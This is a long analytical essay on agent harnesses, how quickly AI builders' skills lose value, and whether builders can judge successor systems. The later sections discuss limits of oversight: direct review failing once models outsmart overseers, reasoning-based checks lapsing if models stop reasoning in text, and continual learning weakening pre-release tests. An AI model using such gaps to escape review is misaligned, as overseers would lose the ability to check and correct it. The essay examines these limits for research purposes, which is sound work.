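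In spring 2023, programs such as AutoGPT ran this loop without supervision, but the models were not reliable enough. As McAteer points out, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would complete the task about 82% of the time. Engineers could add checks and planning stages to catch errors, but better models made fewer errors.

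According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), SWE-agent, a 2024 program for repairing software, did better with an interface designed for language models than with an ordinary command line. The later mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared mini-SWE-agent with two elaborate harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode. They tested seven models on real software faults and also reran the same setups unchanged, which earlier studies had not done. The table gives the number of the 45 hardest tasks that three of the models solved, averaged over repeated runs where there were any:

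| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. On the larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average across four models.

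A model has no clear advantage in a harness built by its own company. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks and found that it solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. It did worse in Anthropic's harness on repository tasks and much better on contest problems, but Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results.

*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) suggests that stronger models need a harness less, based on test results published by Ramp. In a generic harness instead of their own, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. But Muse Wonder, which has a slightly lower general rating than Terra, lost only 0.8. In Liu and Han's tests, the weakest model did best in the simplest harness. So there is only weak evidence that the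 need for a harness declines steadily as models get stronger, although the very best models seem to lose little in a generic one.

A harness can still make a large difference when it removes a specific obstacle. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of conversation and changed only how the harness shortened old results and responded to repeated or stalled work. The model went from solving 43 of 169 tasks to solving 72, and the same change helped three other models. In *OS-Bench* (2026), where agents move software between operating systems, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 tasks in one harness and 21 in another. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) also reports large gains from harness work on long projects, though the engineer reporting them had done that work.

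Adding features to an agent's harness can also make results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes agents that handled a series of requests on the same software. Agents completed no more of these series with any richer harness than with the simpler mini-SWE-agent, and one model did 29 points worse in a richer one.

Skill with harnesses has become more important for cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found that success differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. One reason for the gap in tokens is the fixed text that a harness sends at every step. Claude Code's first request contained 16,581 tokens of this text, compared with 829 for mini-SWE-agent, according to *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026).

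McAteer argues that models keep learning through training to do what the harness did for them, and engineers then delete the parts they no longer need. But what the models learn may not transfer well to other harnesses. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

### How long each skill was valuable

| Skill | Most valued | What replaced it | Approximate time |
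|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 2006–2012 | Better starting weights and more labelled data | 6 years |
| Dropout as an essential tool | 2012–2017 | Batch normalisation and larger datasets | 5 years |
| Recurrent network design | 2014–2018 | Transformers | 4 years |
| Fine-tuning a model per task | 2018–2022 | General models that follow instructions | 4 years |
| Pretraining as the main route to better models | 2020–2024 | Reinforcement learning, alongside pretraining | 4 years, then important again in 2026 |
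| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 2022–2024 | Models trained to reason | 2 years |
| Hand-built agent scaffolding | Since 2022 | Better models, in part | Still useful, mainly for cost and special obstacles |

These dates are rough, and the apparent shortening of skills' useful lives is weak evidence that skills now become obsolete faster, because the skills differ in size. People can learn a useful sentence for a prompt in a minute, but designing recurrent networks requires much more knowledge. Some skills also began earlier than these dates or are still used in niches. Researchers invented the LSTM in 1997, for example, and developers still fine-tune small models to do one job cheaply.

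### Knowledge that has lasted

Gradient descent, the rule for changing weights, is still

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

Backpropagation calculates the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Developers have refined the rule that uses these slopes to adjust the weights, for instance by adapting the step size for each weight, but someone who learned it in 1986 would recognise it. Reinforcement learning changes what the training rewards but still uses slopes to adjust the weights.

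Scaling laws are newer. They describe how the loss falls as a training run gets bigger, commonly in the form

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the amount of computation, and *E* is a floor that more computation can't get below. Developers estimate *a* and *b* from small runs. Suppose three runs, each with ten times the computation of the last, end 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 above the floor. Each tenfold increase removed a fifth of the excess, so the next should bring it to 0.512 above the floor. This lets developers test a design cheaply before they pay for a large run.

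The method of fitting scaling laws has lasted better than some of the advice based on it. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that practitioners with ten times the computation train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected both figures to about 3.2. Practitioners who had followed the first rule had built models that were too large for their training text. Researchers still fit scaling laws, and Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

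Large-scale training also requires engineering that depends little on the kind of network. If a company uses 10,000 processors and each fails once in five years on average, five or six fail on a typical day. Engineers have to keep these failures from destroying weeks of work, whether the processors are training a recurrent network or a transformer.

Data work has kept its value too, although its techniques have changed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result 12.0-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run, so the ratio may differ at that scale.

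Careful evaluation depends on principles older than deep learning. Liu and Han found that agents had fetched the published repair in 71% of the checked trials from early runs with internet access, so they discarded those runs. They also calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Someone who had learned about leaked answers and small samples on older benchmarks could have anticipated both problems.

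### A recipe's half-life

Ho and colleagues provide a way to estimate how quickly a complete training recipe, meaning its algorithms and data, falls behind. They model capability as

capability = *k* × ln(computation) + *b*

Here *k* measures the benefit of extra computation and *b* measures the quality of the training recipe. The estimated value of *k* is 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

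Suppose a company freezes its recipe today. After *t* years, the recipe's efficiency relative to the best new one is 6^(−*t*). It reaches one half when

*t* = ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months

After a year the frozen recipe is about 17% as efficient as the best new one, and after two years less than 3%.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1-fold to 50-fold a year, so the half-life could be as short as about two months or infinitely long. If Patel and Han's two factors multiply, their small models improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which gives a half-life of about 13 months. But they studied only pretraining with public methods.

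The proportion of computation that an improvement saves can depend on the size of the run, as it clearly does for transformers, but Ho and colleagues assume that it is constant. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. This design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times as large, so no single half-life would be right for both.

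Even an exact half-life would apply to a fixed recipe, not to the people who know it. Engineers can adopt improvements as they appear, and many of the people whose recipes fall behind invent the replacements. The calculation also measures computation rather than how much someone has to learn. A better way of filtering web pages might double efficiency without changing the network, the optimiser or the software for 10,000 processors. An engineer would then need to learn one new technique, and the rest of their knowledge would be as useful as before.

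### What builders' ideas are worth

In the December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single training run.

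This suggests that builders' ideas are collectively very valuable. It also fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since most of these ideas improve general methods. Kaplan has a stake here, as a founder of a company that sells the results of such ideas. But the disclosure about computation is specific, and larger training runs alone would not easily explain the models' progress.

It is harder to say how much credit belongs to the ideas themselves. Better data counts as algorithmic progress in estimates like Ho and colleagues', and builders need computation to find out which ideas work. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence:

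progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, doubling computation alone speeds it up by about 37%, and doubling both doubles the speed. The exponents are assumptions, but the model shows why a laboratory's success is imperfect evidence of its researchers' foresight. A group with enough computation can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, even if its members could not have predicted which ones would.

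## How fast the know-how lost value, and which kinds lasted

Since 2010, new methods in speech recognition, vision and translation have become dominant about two years after their first competitive results. Developers often needed several more years to remove the last old components, and they still use much of what the specialists knew.

### The cases side by side

| Old expertise | What replaced it | First competitive result to dominance | When developers dropped the old components | What carried over |
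|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic rules for speech | Hidden Markov models and word counts | 1970s to 1980s, no firm dates | Hand-written grammars never gained a place in IBM's recogniser | Pronunciation lexicons, some phonetics |
| Rules for translation | Statistics | 12–14 years (1993 to 2005–2007) | 2007 at Google, for most languages | Human judging, some grammar |
| Statistical craft in speech | Neural networks | About 2 years (2011–2013) | 2012–2019 at Google | Recordings, error rates, sums over paths |
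| Features and pipelines for language | Pretrained networks, later prompts | 7–10 years (2011 to 2018–2021) | Gradually, over about a decade | Grammar as a way to test models |
| Hand-designed vision features | Convolutional networks | 2 years (2012–2014) | 2015 for region proposals | Datasets, error analysis, geometry |
| Phrase tables for translation | Neural translation | 2 years (2014–2016) | 2016 at Google | Parallel text, the WMT tests |
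| Hand-written chess evaluation | Small neural networks | 2 years 9 months (2017–2020) | 2023 in Stockfish | Alpha-beta search, testing, fast code |
| Dedicated translation networks | General language models | 2 years (2023–2025) | Some developers still build them | The WMT tests, human judging |
| Rules in expert systems | Nothing better at the time | Not applicable | About two thirds had lapsed by 1992 | Ontologies, constraint solvers |

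The 2013 date for speech is a rough one, based on how many large companies had deep learning projects by then.

How long the old knowledge stayed useful depended partly on how much of the system the new method replaced at once. Neural networks first replaced a single part of the speech recogniser, so an expert on pronunciation lexicons could still work on a leading system eight years after the Switchboard result of 2011. Neural translation replaced the whole phrase-based system at once, and expertise in phrase tables stayed useful for only about two years.

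### Which layers lasted

The five layers of a builder's knowledge lost value at different rates. From the shortest-lived to the longest-lived, the order is roughly this:

1. Hand-built components. XCON's rules soon went out of date, and HOG and SIFT lost their place in object recognition soon after AlexNet. The pronunciation lexicon, which lasted for about 40 years, is the main exception.
2. The craft of making one method work. This rarely outlasts the method and can go sooner, as skill in smoothing did.
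3. Theory of the subject matter. Builders stopped programming most of it into their systems early on, but some of it came back in the training data, as phonetics did at Baidu and geometry did in Vision Banana.
4. Knowledge of tasks, data and evaluation. The WMT tests have outlasted two changes of method. Particular measures, such as BLEU, wear out sooner.
5. General mathematics and engineering. Perplexity and backpropagation are the clearest examples, and skill with Lisp machines is an exception.

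Hand-built components tended to lose their value first, though only slightly before craft. Knowledge of tasks, data and evaluation lasted well, but general mathematics lasted longer, partly by definition, because people call mathematics general when it applies to many methods. Mathematics also gave the specialists little advantage, since newcomers had learned it too. Knowledge of the task was probably more useful to them, as it was to Girshick's group when they built R-CNN.

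### Ordinary technical careers

Engineers outside AI research also see their skills go out of date. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how fast this happens using online job advertisements that a data company, Burning Glass Technologies, had gathered from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. They compared about 22.7 million advertisements from 2007 and 2019, which mentioned 15,003 different skills. For each occupation they calculated

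skill change = Σ |share of ads listing the skill in 2019 − share listing it in 2007|

Suppose an occupation has three skills. Flash falls from 30% of advertisements to none, Python rises from 10% to 50%, and teamwork stays at 40%. Adding the sizes of these changes gives a skill change score of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. With thousands of real skills, the average score was 3.01. Computer occupations had the highest score, 4.8, and school teachers were near the bottom, at 1.6.

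Deming and Noray called a skill old if it was common in 2007 and had vanished or become at least five times rarer by 2019. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed such a skill. They called a skill new if it was common in 2019 and had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with under 20% in education and law. In computing and engineering, about 41% of advertisements listed a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years of experience.

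To connect this to pay, Deming and Noray used a simple model:

earnings in year *t* = *w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − *d*)^(*t* − 1)

Here *w* is the career's basic wage, *H* is what the worker learned at university, *a* is what they learn each year on the job, and *d* is the share of tasks that are new each year. If *H* = 10 and *a* = 1, the worker's earnings would double after ten years if no tasks changed. They would rise by 63% if 2% of the tasks were new each year, and by only 20% if 5% were new.

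Survey data on American graduates from 2009 to 2017 fit this pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than others early in their careers and 33% more at age 50. The share of them working in computing or engineering fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, and management jobs in other fields accounted for nearly all of the difference. An earlier version of the study, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), found that the advantage of applied technical degrees fell by more than half in ten years, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. The 2020 study also compares people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, and Deming and Noray accept that other factors, such as different career ladders, must explain part of the pattern.

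These figures suggest that skill decay in ordinary technical work is gradual. It slows the growth of earnings but doesn't make an experienced engineer worth less than a new one. The AI cases look far more abrupt, but they describe skills in much finer detail than job advertisements do. If an advertisement listed "machine learning" as a requirement, an engineer who designed recurrent networks in 2016 and trained transformers in 2019 would have met it in both years. Job advertisements would not have shown most of the changes in the table above.

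Both kinds of evidence indicate that a skill can become obsolete without seriously harming the people who have it. Deming and Noray cite a study of what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash skills fell quickly, but Flash programmers soon learned other skills, so their wages didn't suffer.

### Whether displacement is speeding up

Statistical translation took 12 to 14 years to become dominant and neural translation took two, but much of that difference comes from the choice of starting point. Measured from the first system of each kind, neural translation was no faster. Its basic design dates to 1997, so it took 19 years, while statistical translation took 17 to 19, from 1988 to 2005–2007. Convolutional networks took even longer to catch on in mainstream vision, from the 1980s until 2012.

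The fast cases are also related. Speech recognition, vision and translation all adopted deep networks within about five years, once graphics processors and large datasets had made them practical. They are closer to one change that reached several fields than to three independent measurements of how long a change takes.

Part of the acceleration is probably real, though. In the early 1990s, translation researchers had only occasional government evaluations. Later, the ImageNet contest and the WMT tests let everyone see within a year that a new method had won, and shared code made the winner easier to copy. Both shorten the time between a convincing result and general adoption more than they shorten the years in which an idea exists but doesn't yet work well enough.

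Removal times show no clear trend. Developers took about 14 years to drop most translation rules, eight to remove the old parts of Google's phone recogniser, and five and a half to delete Stockfish's formula, but only two to drop phrase tables.

Deming and Noray produced the only long series on skill turnover in technical jobs. Using newspaper advertisements, they found that the rate of skill change in science and engineering jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, rose again until 1988, and fell in the 1990s. The pay advantage of young technical workers over older ones rose and fell with it, from almost nothing in 1974–1978 to 24% in 1983–1988 and back to 8% in 1994–1998. The series can't show whether turnover is faster now than it was then, because Deming and Noray had to set the average of the older data equal to the average for 2007–2019 to put both on one chart.

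### Three objections to the bitter lesson

The cases above mostly fit Sutton's bitter lesson, but they are known because newer methods displaced built-in knowledge. If such knowledge had stayed useful in many other fields, few historians would have written about them. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, says the lesson becomes clear only in hindsight, when one paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete, and promises a series of counterexamples.

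One way to avoid this bias is to look at what happened next in the fields Sutton named in March 2019. Developers of vision, speech recognition and chess systems continued to remove built-in knowledge, as Sutton predicted. His explanation, that progress from such knowledge eventually levels off, fits chess less well, because Stockfish was still improving with its hand-written formula when the neural network arrived.

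The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days of Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) agreed that Sutton had good examples but disputed what they showed. According to Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, Brooks argued that search and learning succeed only because people put a lot of ingenuity into making them work, so their successes were never victories for pure computation. A reader's response, *Rodney Brooks* (2019), quotes him as saying that most machine learning problems still need a human to design a suitable network. Convolution and attention are examples of such human design.

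Brooks is right about the history, but convolution contains more knowledge of the task than attention does. Convolution reflects a fact about pictures, and researchers needed less of it as they got more images. Attention was designed for translation and now works on images and proteins as well. People keep contributing knowledge of how to make learning work, which Sutton wanted them to work on anyway. The objection leaves him with the weaker thesis that knowledge of the task loses its value while ingenuity about methods keeps it. The two aren't always easy to separate, as convolution shows.

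A third objection is that built-in structure should still pay where data are scarce or where a symmetry is exact. Force fields, which are programs that predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule, are a good test. If a force points to the right and someone turns the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the force must point up. A network that guarantees this is called equivariant:

f(rotated molecule) = rotated f(molecule)

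An ordinary network has to learn rotational symmetry from examples at many angles, while an equivariant network has it built in. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that equivariant networks need far less training data and have become standard tools for force fields and for predicting protein structure. They are also hard to train, even when the built-in symmetry matches the physics, and settings that suit ordinary networks often fail. In some studies, loosening the symmetry rules improved the results, which is surprising if the symmetry is exact.

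Defenders of the bitter lesson can reply that more data will make up the difference, but that depends on how the error falls as the dataset grows. Suppose the error is *a* × *N*^(−*b*) for *N* training examples, with *b* = 0.25. If the built-in symmetry halves *a*, an ordinary network needs 16 times as much data to match it, whatever the size of the dataset. Collecting that much is expensive but possible. If the symmetry instead raises *b* to 0.30, the ordinary network needs about 4 times as much data to match a thousand examples and about 16 times as much to match a million. The advantage then grows with the dataset, and waiting for cheaper computation doesn't help.

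Researchers have to measure whether built-in symmetry still helps for each kind of problem. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, chaitjo expects it to remain relevant for simulating molecules and predicting their properties, while programs that generate new molecules will probably give it up in favour of scaling. The wider record favours scaling. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes carefully designed, mathematically principled networks as having brought only marginal improvements, while larger training runs brought remarkable new abilities. That judgement is about machine learning as a whole, though, and molecules have exact symmetries that language does not.

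Data can also be scarce because they go out of date. Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that the bitter lesson holds only where the rules stay the same, as in physics and games, and that simple models based on expert knowledge do better in medicine and finance. One test was to predict which intensive care patients would die. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network scored 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later patients. A simple formula using expert-chosen measurements scored 0.733 on the training data and 0.739 on later patients.

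Lukas counts this as a win for the simple formula because it was more stable. But the network was still better on the later patients, and its worst result, 0.740, beat the formula's worst, 0.716. A hospital that wanted to rank its patients correctly would choose the network, though it shouldn't trust the 0.954. Lukas also found that a checklist of conditions, such as stable rules and plentiful data, matched the type of model that did better in 13 of 15 fields, but calls this exploratory. The checklist fits the cases here reasonably well, with chess at the stable extreme and XCON's changing products at the other.

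### Specialised and general models in 2026

In 2026 the debate has shifted to whether one general model can replace many specialised ones. Sutton's question was about hand-built knowledge, which is a different matter, because a specialised system can contain little of it. Stockfish's neural network, for example, works only for chess, but its weights come from training.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect specialised AI systems to beat general ones. They argue that a system with limited energy does better by using it all on a few tasks. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method is best on every possible problem. The theorem only weakly supports a claim about real tasks, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern. Real tasks have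 a lot in common, so what a model learns from one can help with another. General language models beat dedicated translation engines in 2025, even though they use most of their capacity for other things. The energy argument is stronger, at least on cost, and it fits the success of the small translation model Lumen.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, molecules and proteins, to see whether language models can replace networks designed for such data. They were competitive in a few situations, such as making predictions from a handful of examples, but Rezaee found no evidence of general replacement. Some apparent successes had other causes. When one research group removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, the systems performed as well or better and ran up to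 a thousand times faster. Another group found that rewording the description of the same graphs changed a model's accuracy by between 5 and 62 percentage points, depending on the task, which shouldn't happen if the model understood the graph.

Rezaee also noticed that researchers working on proteins, tables and chemistry had all tried plain text first, then put some specialised structure back. The review is limited because one person chose the papers, and a second rater agreed with the choices only moderately well. The papers, which go back to 2016, also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

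The review is also difficult to use for judging expertise. If a language model writes a program that does the specialised computation, Rezaee counts this as directing a specialised tool rather than replacing it. That is sensible for a question about computation, but who writes the program matters much more for the specialists. A model that can write good specialised code on request may displace their know-how even if the specialised method survives.

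Protein design shows both how know-how can lose value and how it can last. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes the experiments. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose the candidates. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

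| Test | GPT-6 models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment, by computer | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold, by computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein, by computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

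The two laboratory rates come from different experiments, so they can be compared only roughly. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target and only one was for the hardest. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

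If the computer tests are a fair guide, protein design has reached its first competitive result, which is the starting point for the years to dominance in the table above. Specialists still do much of the work, mostly the kind that lasted longest in the other fields. Onava's laboratory had to test which designs attached to their targets. According to oaoage, tests of the proteins' stability, safety and biological activity come later.

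## Whether today's builders can be trusted about the systems that come next

In most of these cases, the specialists knew their own systems better than anyone else did, and many still misjudged what would replace them. A sceptic can turn this record into an argument against trusting today's frontier builders when they talk about successor systems:

1. Builders' knowledge belongs to the method they work with.
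2. AI researchers replace their methods from time to time.
3. The next systems may therefore use a different method.
4. So what builders say about those systems carries little authority.

### How far the premises hold

When the method changes, a builder's hand-built components and craft usually lose their value, while knowledge of data and evaluation tends to last. If a builder says that future scores on a benchmark will be too high because its answers have leaked onto the internet, that could be just as true of a system that works differently. If the builder says that training will stay stable at ten times the present size, the claim is based on craft, and a new method could make it worthless.

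How often researchers replace their methods depends on what counts as a method. Asking a model to think step by step was a valuable trick for about two years. The transformer has lasted nine years so far, and backpropagation has been in wide use for forty. Translation has the clearest dates for changes in the basic method, with three between 1988 and 2026. If such changes came at random at that average rate, the probability of getting through the next *t* years without one would be

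P(no change) = e^(−3*t*/38)

This gives crude estimates of 85% for two years, 67% for five and 45% for ten. Translation is a well-known case partly because its methods changed so often, which makes the rate look too high for AI in general. But many more people are searching for new methods today than in 1988, so the rate could also be too low.

Sceptics need to estimate how likely the methods are to change before the date of a forecast, because the mere possibility of a new method proves very little. If the chance of a change is one in seven within two years and better than even within ten, that is a poor reason to dismiss a forecast about 2027 but a good reason to discount one about 2036.

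### Four kinds of successor

How far today's builders can be trusted about the next system depends on what kind of system it is. It could scale up the present method, add new parts to it, use a different method, or be designed largely by AI systems.

If developers just train a bigger model of today's kind, their cost estimates should be their most reliable predictions. Scaling laws let them estimate the loss before they pay for a training run, and they know roughly how many processors will fail during it. They know less about what the model will be able to do, as Pachocki concedes. Claims about supervision can become outdated even when the method hasn't changed. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing their work directly, and they use other models to help mainly because there is so much to read. Direct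 review stops being reliable once a system is smarter than its overseers, because they may be unable to follow what it does or spot subtle problems.

A design change can invalidate a safety claim while leaving most of the engineering intact. One way to check a reasoning model is to read what it writes before it answers. This works only if the model reasons in readable text and the text reflects how it reaches its answer. Today's models write one token at a time and read back what they have written, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through words. If developers instead let the network pass its internal numbers straight to the next step, overseers would have no written reasoning to check, even though the transformer, data and processors could stay much the same and cost estimates might need only a modest correction.

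Continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights while people use it, would similarly make testing less reliable. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the risks of brain-like AI, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A test before release would then be weak evidence of what the system could do a month afterwards.

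If the method changed, today's cost estimates would no longer apply either. Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which LSTMs and transformers had different curves of performance against computation, and he expects today's curves to be irrelevant to the next method. He guesses that developers could train a human-level AI of the new kind on something like one consumer graphics card. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train such systems, and governments would gain little from watching a few giant data centres. Today's builders might also no longer need their skill at keeping 10,000 processors running.

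If AI systems largely designed the successor, how much of builders' old knowledge still applied would depend on whether the design was a better transformer or something unfamiliar. Builders could measure the system's cost and benchmark scores, but they would lack the skill that people gain from trying things that don't work. An engineer who has watched fifty designs fail can recognize early signs of trouble, but an engineer whose AI agents ran those experiments has only the agents' records.

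| Successor | Cost estimates | Training behaviour | Known failure modes | Safety checks that rely on readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present method, scaled up | Mostly hold | Mostly holds | Partly hold, but new abilities can bring new failures | Hold while people can follow the reasoning |
| Same method, new parts | Need correcting | Holds for the old parts | Partly hold | Lapse if the model stops reasoning in text |
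| Different method | Lapse | Lapses | Mostly lapse | Lapse unless the new method also reasons in text |
| Designed largely by AI | Depend on the design | Depends on the design | Need fresh testing | Depend on the design |

### Whether the present method will continue

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in his essay "Prosaic AI alignment" for assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be prosaic. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It would be prosaic if developers reached it without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence", according to the definition quoted in AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*. The assumption lets researchers test safety techniques on existing systems. It can be sensible even for someone who thinks a new method is more likely, because nobody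 can experiment on a method that hasn't been invented. But a technique that works on existing systems may not work on systems built with a new method.

Byrnes thinks that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field. He says many of them will agree that the method could change if asked directly, but they answer every other question about the future as if it couldn't. If he is right, much of the confident talk about future AI depends on the assumption that the method will stay the same, and the speakers no longer notice they are making it.

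Byrnes expects a different method, built on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he believes language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the human brain. Its learning method has to be simple enough to fit in our genome, and the same brain design let people invent farming, science and computers, which evolution had not prepared them for. He thinks that once a method of this kind does anything impressive, researchers will need only 0 to 30 person-years to reach superintelligence. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models.

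The brain is good evidence that another method can work. It is much weaker evidence that language models can't reach the same level, and Byrnes says he doesn't argue for that part of his view. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that modern language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet developers needed many years to get from there to today's models. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes responds to this kind of objection. He says the long series of improvements, to the extent that it is real, comes from language models' reliance on data and computation, which brain-like AI would not share.

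Convolutional networks partly fit his account. They took over computer vision quickly after decades on its margins, but many research groups then needed years to bring the error rate down to its final level.

In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts. A model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and its weights don't change when something unexpected happens.

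Sutton wants systems that act, observe the results and adjust for as long as they run. They can learn from distant goals through temporal-difference learning, which he helped invent. The system continually predicts how well things will turn out and learns from changes in that prediction. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, and capturing a bishop raises this to 70%, the 20-point rise rewards the capture immediately, before the game ends.

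Many people have used the bitter lesson to justify scaling up language models. Sutton told Patel that these models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text they are trained on. If systems that learn from experience overtake them, he will count it as another instance of the lesson. He also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

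Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said they could in principle, but that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into it. "Always" is too strong, since Stockfish's neural network surpassed the experts' formula after first learning to imitate it, and OpenAI built its reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning to language models. Patel made a similar point about models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of its assumptions, while it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

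Yann LeCun shares Sutton's doubts about language models. He has argued for years that predicting text is not enough, and that machines need to learn how the physical world changes and use that knowledge to plan.

Leading researchers at the frontier laboratories implied a different view in 2026. Pachocki's forecast for 2027 and Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress both concern better ways of training language models. Both men expect new ideas to matter, but within the present method. Rapid progress is evidence that the method has further to go, but it doesn't rule out a better one. For example, Stockfish's hand-written formula for evaluating chess positions was still improving when a neural network replaced it.

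### AI's part in designing its successors

Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts of AI's role in its own research within two months. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. In an interview on 29 November, described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors.

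The safety report's figures, as reported by The News International, fit both statements. AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

AI can do much of the work in a project without making the whole project much faster. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 73% of the original time (70% + 3%), so research moves about 37% faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, research would move only 43% faster, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and wait for training runs to finish.

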